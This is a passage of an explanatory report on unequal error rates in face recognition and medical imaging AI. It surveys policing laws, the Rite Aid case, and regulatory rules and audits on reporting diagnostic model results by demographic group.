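This is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, because the harm would be very hard to detect. Robert Williams knew at once that the police had the wrong man, and he had an alibi and a court record to prove it. When a model wrongly clears a patient's scan, the patient goes home reassured. If a tumour is found a year later, it may have been invisible on the first scan, or the doctor may have missed it independently of the model. The patient may not know that the hospital used a model.

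Even when a model causes harm, it may be impossible to identify who was harmed. Suppose a hospital's model misses disease in 10% of sick patients in one group and 20% in another, and each group has 500 sick patients. It misses 50 patients in the first group and 100 in the second. That is 50 more than it would miss in the second group at the first group's error rate, but no one can tell which of the 100 patients those are.

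Comparing whole groups can reveal this kind of harm, but only if there is an independent test to check against. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through a clip on the finger, are an example from outside imaging. Hospitals had used them for decades before *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared their readings with blood samples taken at almost the same time. Among patients whose readings looked safe, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had dangerously low oxygen. The comparison was possible because intensive care units routinely take both measurements. But hospitals rarely have a second, independent diagnosis for a scan that a model and a doctor have both called normal. To find out whether a model misses disease more often in some groups, they would have to store its original output, follow the patients it cleared and compare later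 diagnoses by group.

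## Laws and regulators on face recognition

Laws on face recognition mainly forbid certain uses, require testing, limit what police may do with a match, or punish harm afterwards. Few limit how far error rates may differ between groups, so their effect on unequal errors is mostly indirect.

In the United States, most of the rules on face recognition come from states and cities. The country still had no federal law on the technology in August 2025, according to Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025). The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically on face recognition. Michigan Public's count of 23 states also includes laws on how companies collect faces, voices and other biometric data.

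### Bans on particular uses

In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its police and other departments to use face recognition. Boston and Minneapolis later passed similar bans. These laws usually apply to city agencies but not to shops, state police or federal agents, although Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

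If police stop running face recognition searches, they stop making false matches in every group, but a city ban is easy to get around. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked other police forces to run searches for them.

Some lawmakers have loosened or dropped their restrictions on face recognition. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020, then allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes in 2022, after murders rose. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition in the United States* describes Virginia's original rule, which required the legislature's approval before police could use the technology. In 2022, the state began to allow searches under set conditions. California let a three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expire in 2023.

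Other states ban only certain uses. New Hampshire and Oregon forbade face recognition with police body cameras, according to a 2024 map in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* from Tech Policy Press. Montana bars all state and local agencies from using continuous facial surveillance, under the Montana Code Annotated's *Prohibition of continuous facial surveillance* (2025).

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition to identify people in public places, with three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or look for suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing these uses, and a judge or independent authority must approve each one, though in an emergency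 police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. London's routine deployments, with their long watchlists, would be hard to fit into these exceptions.

The Act also bans anyone from building a face database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It doesn't ban searching stored photographs after a crime, the kind of search that led to the known wrongful arrests in the United States.

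### Duties to test for bias

The leading court ruling on bias testing is British. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that South Wales Police had scanned his face with live cameras in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, partly because the force had breached the public sector equality duty, a requirement in the Equality Act 2010 that public bodies consider how their actions might discriminate.

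The judges found that the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, either itself or through an independent test. They did not find that the software was in fact biased. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the force. The court also held that having an officer check each match was not enough, since people also misidentify faces.

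The equality duty requires police and other public bodies to check for bias, not to achieve equal error rates. The London and South Wales forces later had the National Physical Laboratory test their live software, and the results gave them a good reason not to set the threshold below 0.6. The ruling had less effect on searches of stored photographs. Police chiefs learned of the bias in the national database software only in 2024, four years after the ruling.

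The ICO has also told police forces to keep better records and to check their systems for accuracy and bias. It audited five forces and found better compliance for live cameras than for searches of stored images, according to *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026). The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) adds that routine tests should cover the mix of people on a watchlist as well as the software. Essex Police paused its use of live cameras before its audit because of possible accuracy and bias problems.

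Two American states have laws that address unequal accuracy in face recognition. Virginia's 2022 law allows police to use only algorithms that have found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test and that show "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or sex. The 98% rule limits missed matches, but false matches differ far more between groups. The law doesn't define "minimal," so it is unclear whether an algorithm with ten times as many false matches for one group as for another would pass.

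Washington State requires suppliers to let outsiders test any face recognition system that a state or local agency uses. If a test shows a material and unfair difference between groups, the supplier must produce a plan to reduce it within 90 days. This rule is more useful than a fixed pass mark because it still applies after the sale, but it works only if someone pays for the tests.

The AI Act's testing duties are more detailed but don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include software that searches for a face among many but not software that only verifies a traveller's identity at a passport gate. Developers will have to use sufficiently representative data, look for bias, and tell buyers how accurate the system is, including for particular groups where appropriate. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27,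 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for face recognition and other uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. (The National Law Review gives both dates in its 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.)

None of these laws specifies how to calculate the difference in error rates between groups, but an international standard published in 2024, ISO/IEC 19795-10, does. It sets out how testers should define demographic groups, estimate each group's error rates and report the variation between them. This should make results from different tests easier to compare. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it sets no limit on how much error rates may differ between groups.

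### Limits on what police may do with a match

Montana requires police to get a warrant before a facial recognition search. The statute, as published by FindLaw, allows these searches only for investigating serious crimes and requires probable cause to believe that the person in the image committed, witnessed or was a victim of one. Emergencies are exempt, according to the National Law Review's *Montana Passes Law Regulating Facial Recognition Use by Police*. Utah also requires a warrant for most police uses, according to ID Tech Wire's *States Advance Facial Recognition Laws Amid Absence of U.S. Federal Regulation* (2025).

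A warrant of this kind reduces the number of searches but does little to make a match more reliable. The judge decides before the search is run, based on whether the person in the picture was involved in a crime. In Robert Williams's case, the video clearly showed a man stealing watches, so a judge could have approved the search, and the software would still have returned the wrong man. Only the limit to serious crimes might have prevented the search.

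Maryland's law took effect in October 2024 and does not require a warrant, although BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reports that it does. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 182* limits searches to a list of crimes that includes violent offences, trafficking, stalking and hate crimes but not ordinary shoplifting. Police may not use live face recognition in criminal investigations, and a trained person must verify each result before anyone acts on it. Prosecutors must tell defendants if the case involved a face recognition search, and may not use the result as evidence at trial.

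In Maryland, a match can help justify an arrest only if police also have "additional, independently obtained evidence." The law leaves open whether a witness's choice from a photo line-up counts. Police may not tell the witness beforehand that software picked the suspect, but the witness may still pick the same lookalike as the software. The law also sets no accuracy standard. Agencies must audit their compliance every year, and anyone can sue to make them obey the law.

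Detroit's rules close this loophole. They come from the June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, under which the city paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Under the terms in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), police may not hold a line-up based on a match alone, and a match plus a line-up is never enough to seek an arrest warrant. A detective must record the other evidence and get two supervisors to approve the request.

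If police hold a line-up, they may not use the photograph that the software returned. They must show the witness one picture at a time, so that the witness can't just pick the best likeness. Analysts also have to record the quality of the image and how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database but did not come up. If the database holds five pictures of a man and the search returns only one, the other four are evidence that he is the wrong man.

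The settlement binds only Detroit's police, and a federal court can enforce it for four years. It also required an audit of every case since February 2017 in which face recognition had helped police get an arrest warrant (Acker and O'Hara, 2023, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). The department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had finished the audit, but it could not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

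The department ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, down 91% from 2023. The settlement may not explain the whole drop, because the police chief had already announced stricter rules in August 2023. All nine searches in 2025 were for Black men, in a city where about three-quarters of residents are Black, and only one produced a lead. By cutting the number of searches, the new rules have greatly reduced Black residents' exposure to false matches, but they have not made the software any fairer.

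From December 2027, the EU will also require two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can waive this for police. A second reviewer may catch careless mistakes but could be misled by the same resemblance between two faces as the first.

### The case against Rite Aid

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. In December 2023 it sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 without telling customers. According to the complaint (FTC, 2023), staff built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people they suspected of shoplifting or other offences. When the software matched a customer to the list, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Most entries included an instruction to ask the person to leave and call the police if they refused.

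The FTC alleged failures at almost every stage. Rite Aid never asked its two suppliers for test results, and it didn't measure false alerts during its own trial. One supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Many of the watchlist pictures were blurry or badly lit. An employee complained that the store cameras did not adjust to changing daylight and produced their worst pictures at night, when many of the incidents happened.

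Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but in nearly all cases the company didn't check that employees had received it, and the training materials barely mentioned false matches. Employees generally couldn't see a match's score. Most people on the watchlist had no recorded name, so employees couldn't check a customer's identity by asking for a name. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts.

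One watchlist picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days. A picture uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020 had produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. They also called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair."

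Customers in non-white areas were more exposed to these mistakes because of where Rite Aid installed the cameras. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40% of the stores with face recognition were in such areas. Stores elsewhere were therefore about six times as likely to have the cameras.

There is only indirect evidence that the software itself was less accurate for some groups. The FTC told the press that false positives were more likely in mainly Black and Asian areas. The complaint supports this by showing that alerts there were more likely to have low scores and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. Nobody can calculate each group's error rate, because Rite Aid did not keep the necessary records.

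No court tested these allegations, because Rite Aid settled at once. The company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them and had used the technology in only a limited number of stores, according to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023). The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. Before using any similar system, the company would have to prove it was accurate, and it would have to shut the system down if errors put customers at risk, according to the FTC.

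These testing rules never had a chance to work because Rite Aid had closed all its stores by October 2025 (*Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide*, Washington Examiner, 2025). The case is still a warning to other retailers that the FTC may treat a failure to test for unequal errors as part of an unfair practice. But the agency acts against one company at a time, after the harm is done, and its consumer protection powers don't cover police forces.

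### The British plan of November 2026

On November 4, 2026, the British government promised a law on police face recognition in England and Wales, but none of it is in force. Two weeks later, the biometrics commissioner, William Webster, was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. The table compares current law with the proposals in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

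| Subject | In force now | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General police powers, limited by human rights, equality and data protection law | A statute on biometric technologies, including face recognition |
| Bias testing | The equality duty, as the Bridges ruling interprets it | Independent tests for bias by age, sex and race |
| Oversight | Several bodies, including the ICO and the biometrics commissioner | A new watchdog able to seek a court injunction against a force |
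| Shops | Mainly data protection law | A separate legal code for businesses that use the technology against crime |

The power to seek an injunction could matter most, because a force that ignored a bad test result could lose the use of its system. But the government mentions this power only for extreme cases, and it hasn't said how large a difference between groups would count as bias. The Home Office describes the new algorithm for searching stored photographs as "without bias," although the National Physical Laboratory found differences between groups at some thresholds.

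Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks who will decide whether a technology is acceptable, how the code for businesses will be enforced, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. Scotland's government is more cautious and intends to make sure that police use is lawful before any deployments start, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

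### Whether to ban police use

Supporters of a ban argue that the arrests in Michigan and Florida show that written rules have already failed. An ACLU lawyer told BridgeDetroit that even Detroit's nine searches a year were too many and the number should be zero.

Supporters of regulated use reply that a ban would also stop searches that find dangerous people and missing children. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the technology helped New York police make 2,878 arrests in the first five years they used it, and that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. In Croydon, south London, a six-month trial of fixed cameras led to 173 arrests, according to the Home Office. Crime there was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, but without a comparison with similar areas, this doesn't show that the cameras caused the fall.

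A ban would not end unequal mistakes, because police would rely more on witnesses and on officers comparing photographs by eye, who make them too. For investigations of serious crimes, Detroit's rules seem better than a ban, because they let police use a match as a possible lead but forbid the shortcut that turned a lookalike into a suspect. That advantage depends on police following the rules, which is easier to ensure when a court can enforce them.

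Another objection to live cameras would remain however accurate the software became. Bridges was not on a watchlist, and the software did not mistake him for anyone who was. The Court of Appeal still found that the police had violated his right to privacy, because their rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The campaign group EPIC similarly argues in *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* that face surveillance can be harmful in any context. Even with perfect software, Rite Aid would have watched customers in non-white areas more closely than others.

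At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The software had identified the other 79 correctly too, but they may have been complying with their conditions. Some people will think the seven arrests justify the other stops, but a bias test doesn't help to decide whether they do. Limits on where police may use cameras and whom they may put on a watchlist are more relevant. The British plan would allow live cameras only where officers believe wanted people could be present, which in a large city might be almost anywhere.

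## Laws, regulators and reporting rules for diagnostic models

In most countries, a company can sell face recognition software without a regulator's approval. Software that reads medical scans counts as a medical device, so a regulator or an authorized inspection body usually has to assess it before hospitals can buy it. That assessment would be a good time to check for unequal error rates, but the law rarely requires developers to publish results by group.

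### Clearance by comparison with an older device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may be sold. More than three-quarters of the AI devices the FDA had authorized by December 2025 were for radiology (Lunde, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

Almost all FDA-cleared AI medical devices took the 510(k) route, which requires the developer to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through a fuller review called De Novo, and the riskiest need premarket approval, the strictest route. Of the 691 AI devices that Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 took the 510(k) route, 20 took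 De Novo and 3 had premarket approval.

510(k) review, which compares a device with a predicate, is quicker than De Novo review. In 2024 the median times were 151 and 372 days respectively (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). About a third of the predicates that year did not use AI.

Comparing two products only on overall sensitivity can hide a new gap between groups. Suppose an older product detects 85% of disease in every group. A new one detects 87% in white patients, who make up 80% of the sick patients in the test, and 77% in everyone else. Its overall sensitivity is also 85%, so the two products look equivalent unless someone breaks the results down by group.

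Developers submit their test results and draft labelling with the application, and the FDA can ask at this step for results broken down by sex, age or race. Its binding rules for several types of image-reading software require the labelling to summarize results by relevant factors. The rules give disease stage and imaging equipment as examples, but don't mention sex, age or race. Separate, non-binding FDA guidance encourages developers to analyse results by these characteristics.

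After clearing a diagnostic model, the FDA posts a short summary, usually written by the manufacturer. The agency doesn't publish the full application, and the manufacturer doesn't have to publish the evidence in a journal.

### What the public summaries contain

Several teams have read these summaries for information about the patients in the tests. One of the largest audits is *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues. A dash in the table means the audit has no comparable figure.

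| Audit | Devices | Summaries giving patients' sex | Age | Race or ethnicity | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692, up to 2023 | – | 18.4% | 3.6% | – |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, up to July 2023 | – | – | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, from 2024 | 43.5% | – | 15.5% | – |

Lin and colleagues describe their 4.5% as the share of summaries with demographic characteristics, but they break it down only by the proportion of ethnic minority patients, so it probably refers to race and ethnicity. If so, it is close to Muralidharan's figure. The 4.5% is also close to the result of an earlier audit of 151 imaging algorithms, which found patient demographics for only 4%, according to AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*.

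Lin's team found that the summaries gave results by sex for 49 of the 691 devices, by age for 37, by race or ethnicity for 17 and by skin tone for one.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) gives higher figures. Of 505 devices with a clinical study, 28.7% had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups. But these percentages leave out another 398 devices whose summaries reported no clinical study, and the "information" may sometimes be only the number of men and women tested.

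Reporting has improved. Lin and colleagues found results by group for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared since. The share of summaries giving race or ethnicity has risen about fourfold, if the 2024 figure is comparable with the earlier ones. But a hospital still can't tell from most summaries whether a product was tested on patients like its own.

A result missing from the summary doesn't prove that nobody did the test, because the developer may have given the result only to the FDA. Either way, hospitals comparing products can't see it.

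Japan's public documents contain even less. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products gave results by make of scanner. One, which detects lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners.

### Published studies of products on sale

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 published studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Of the 545 studies, 392 gave the number of patients in each group by sex, age or race, but only 77 also gave the product's performance in each group. Only eight studies gave both for race or ethnicity.

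Chest X-ray studies did better than most, with 30% reporting results by group, compared with 10% of CT studies. Manufacturer-funded studies were not clearly better or worse.

Walston and colleagues found no significant improvement over time, but their estimate is too uncertain to show that reporting stayed the same. The odds that a study gave results by group rose by an estimated 4% a year, with a margin of error from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. At 13% a year, the odds would more than triple in ten years.

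### The FDA's draft guidance of 2025

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that would make results by group a normal part of an application. It recommends that a product's labelling describe the demographic mix of the training data and state how well the product works in important subgroups, including those defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, location and equipment. It also recommends giving a margin of error for every estimate.

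Some products let a hospital choose the cut-off. For these, the draft recommends reporting subgroup results at each cut-off where applicable. This is useful because a cut-off can be fair on one kind of error and unfair on another, as in the British police tests. The draft also includes a sample "model card", a short standard summary that a developer could publish with its clearance documents.

The guidance would not be binding even once final, but developers tend to follow FDA recommendations because ignoring them can slow a review. Two trade associations complained that the draft partly repeated existing guidance (McCarty, 2025, *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*).

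The FDA has been slow to finish its draft guidance on AI. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the second-tier list, which is for documents the agency would publish if resources allowed. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency moved it to the top tier for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Final guidance on pulse oximeters, which miss low oxygen more often in Black patients, is on the new second-tier list.

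### The anti-discrimination rule for hospitals

FDA clearance rules apply to developers, while Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, applies to hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal health funding. It forbids them to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) extended this ban to "patient care decision support tools" in 45 CFR 92.210. The term covers any automated or non-automated tool that supports clinical decisions, so it includes imaging AI and paper charts.

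Since May 1, 2025, these organizations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A hospital would typically keep a list of its tools, ask suppliers what data each one uses, and change or restrict any that disadvantage a group.

A duty to look for problems in tools whose inputs measure race suits a kidney formula with a term for race better than an X-ray model. An imaging model often receives only the scan, so a hospital could argue that none of the model's inputs measures race, even though networks can recognize race from the image. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital might have no specific duty to look for a problem.

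The 2024 rule's decision-tool provision still appears to be in force. It is separate from the rule's parts on gender identity. A federal court struck down those parts in October 2025, and HHS announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*.

Enforcement is much less certain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned before the 2025 deadline that HHS had taken down several online compliance resources and was reorganizing, leaving its intentions unclear. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended differences in outcome. An imaging model's unequal error rates would almost always be unintended, so a federal case against a hospital over them seems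 unlikely for now.

### Device law in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation leaves most assessments to "notified bodies", organizations that national authorities have approved to inspect devices. A device that passes gets a CE mark and can be sold throughout the EU. The developer must show that the device works in the patients it is meant for, and must keep collecting evidence once it is on sale. The regulation has no general requirement to report results by sex, age or race.

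Outsiders can see even less in Europe than in the United States. The EU regulation requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, and most imaging models are in neither category. Windecker and colleagues point out that Europe also has no official public list of CE-marked AI devices. An audit like Lin's would therefore be hard to repeat there.

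The EU AI Act's requirements on data and bias will also apply to medical devices that use AI and need a notified body's assessment, including most diagnostic imaging software. Many European hospitals don't record ethnicity, and privacy law restricts its use, but the Act lets developers process this and other sensitive data when they can't detect or correct bias any other way.

The Digital Omnibus delayed these duties for medical devices until August 2, 2028. Even then, developers will only have to include any accuracy figures for particular groups in the instructions for use, not publish them. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed changes to device law that would largely exempt medical devices from the Act's direct requirements. If the changes become law, the bias duties may never apply in their present form.

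### The British equity review

During the COVID-19 pandemic, British ministers became concerned that pulse oximeters were less accurate on darker skin, and they asked Margaret Whitehead, a public health professor, to lead an independent review of unequal performance in medical devices. The review's report, *Equity in Medical Devices*, published in March 2024, also covered AI. It warned that models could miss more disease in women, ethnic minorities and poorer patients. Its 18 recommendations included more openness about who is in the training data and enough money for regulators to monitor AI devices across the whole population.

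The government broadly agreed. It said the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices, had started asking for a description of how each new device would address bias. A description is easier to provide than test results, and the government set no limit on differences between groups.

Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. The MHRA set up a national commission that year to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Under the existing rules, which come from older EU law, developers can still certify some diagnostic software themselves. The MHRA has said it plans to move much of this software into higher risk classes, which need outside assessment.

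### Describing datasets and reporting studies

A developer can't test a model by race or age if the dataset doesn't record them. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2025), by Joseph Alderman and colleagues, sets out 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, an international project that consulted more than 350 people in 58 countries. Under 18 of them, people who create datasets should state who is in the data and who is missing, how staff recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, and any known biases, including those in the labels. Under the other 11, people who use the data should identify the groups most at risk of harm, measure performance in each, and report any gaps they can't resolve.

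Before these recommendations, only 17% of 23 public chest X-ray datasets reported race or ethnicity, according to the Radiological Society of North America.

Public imaging datasets also underrepresent children. Researchers reviewed more than 200 of these datasets and found that a third of the images had no age information, according to *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* from Cincinnati Children's. Fewer than 2% of the remaining images were of children, who account for about 4% of American scans. AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, which summarizes the same study, reports that models trained on adults to detect an enlarged heart gave the most false positives in children under two. This may be because a healthy baby's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's.

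Journals use checklists to specify what authors must report. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024 for prediction models, includes performance in important subgroups. CLAIM, a checklist for medical imaging, includes the demographic characteristics of the patients in each part of the data.

There is little evidence so far that authors are following this advice. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 46% of AI studies in eye research reported race, ethnicity or ancestry in 2020, 24% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 35% in 2023. But it is too early to say that the newer checklists have failed, because those studies all came out before TRIPOD+AI, and Walston's search ended in November 2024, only months after TRIPOD+AI was published.

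### Should regulators require results by group?

The case for a requirement is that an overall result can conceal a serious failure. If a group makes up a share x of the sick patients in a test, the overall sensitivity is x × (sensitivity in the group) + (1 − x) × (sensitivity in everyone else). The worst possible result for the group occurs when the model detects every sick patient outside it. Walston's team therefore calculates the lowest sensitivity consistent with an overall sensitivity S as

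1 − (1 − S)/x

They apply this formula to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%. Women made up 47% of the patients, so the product's sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. Asian patients typically made up 14% of patients in the studies that reported their share. For a group that small, the formula gives a number below zero, which means the product could miss every sick Asian patient and still average 84%.

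That extreme is far-fetched, because the product would have to detect about 98% of disease in everyone else. But a gap of 20 points is plausible, and it would be just as invisible in the overall score. A model that detected 87% of disease in most patients and 67% in the smaller group would also score 84% overall.

Opponents of a requirement can point out that most tests are too small to measure such gaps. Among the devices in Lin's audit that reported a number, the median test had 300 patients. If 100 of them were sick and 14 of those were Asian, the margin of error for sensitivity in Asian patients would be about 20 percentage points either way. Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

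Larger tests cost more. Walston and colleagues calculate that a tuberculosis study needs at least 139 men and 139 women with the disease to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points for each sex. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, the study must test about 2,800 people. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined, 14 were probably too small. Even a study that met the minimum would measure the difference in sensitivity between men and women only to within about seven points.

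The cost argument is weaker for imaging than for drugs, though. A drug trial has to recruit and treat new patients, but an imaging developer can usually run its model on scans that hospitals already hold. It can pick 139 sick women from an archive without also scanning 1,250 healthy ones, and can include extra patients from small groups. Most of the tests in Lin's audit with a reported timing used existing data. Finding enough patients is harder for rare diseases in small groups, and in hospitals that don't record ethnicity.

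A sensible rule would therefore treat large and small groups differently. Regulators could require precise results for men, women and broad age bands, which usually have enough scans. For smaller groups, they could require developers to publish the margin of error and the number of sick patients tested, so that a hospital would know if a developer had tested its product on only 14 sick Asian patients. They could also require developers to collect more data on these groups after the sale.

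### Testing and monitoring in the hospital

Even a good test before clearance can't guarantee that a model will be fair to a particular hospital's patients, because fairness at one hospital may not carry over to another. A careful hospital first runs a new model without showing doctors its output, and compares that output with radiologists' reports for each group of patients. It repeats the comparison at intervals, and whenever it changes its scanners or the developer updates the software. This takes fairly little extra work, since radiologists usually write a report on every scan, but it can't reveal disease that both the model and the radiologists missed.

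Many hospitals don't do their own checks of the predictive models they use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals. Of those using predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The survey mostly concerned models built into patient record systems, so the figures for imaging may differ.

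One hospital may also have too few patients to measure a gap in detection rates precisely. Suppose a large hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year and 500 of them (1%) show a collapsed lung. If 300 of those 500 patients are white and 75 are Black, and the model detects about 80% of cases, the hospital could use a year's data to measure the gap between the two groups to within about 10 percentage points. Twenty such hospitals pooling their results could measure it to within about two points.

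The FDA's system for reporting harm is unlikely to reveal such gaps. By November 2024 it had received 489 reports about 36 of the devices in Lin and colleagues' audit, and 458 of those reports concerned malfunctions. When a model misses more disease in one group, a doctor wouldn't notice a malfunction from a single patient.

Monitoring may soon matter more, at least for generative AI, which can draft text such as radiology reports. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about these devices before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). For unequal error rates, this would be a good exchange only if someone collected the results by group, because otherwise the monitoring would not make up for the weaker checks before sale.

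Groups representing hospitals and doctors don't want that job to fall mainly on their members. They have asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is partly right for differences between patient groups, because a developer can compare results from all its customers, while a hospital sees only its own patients. But the developer needs hospitals to supply the diagnoses and the patients' characteristics, so neither can do the monitoring alone.
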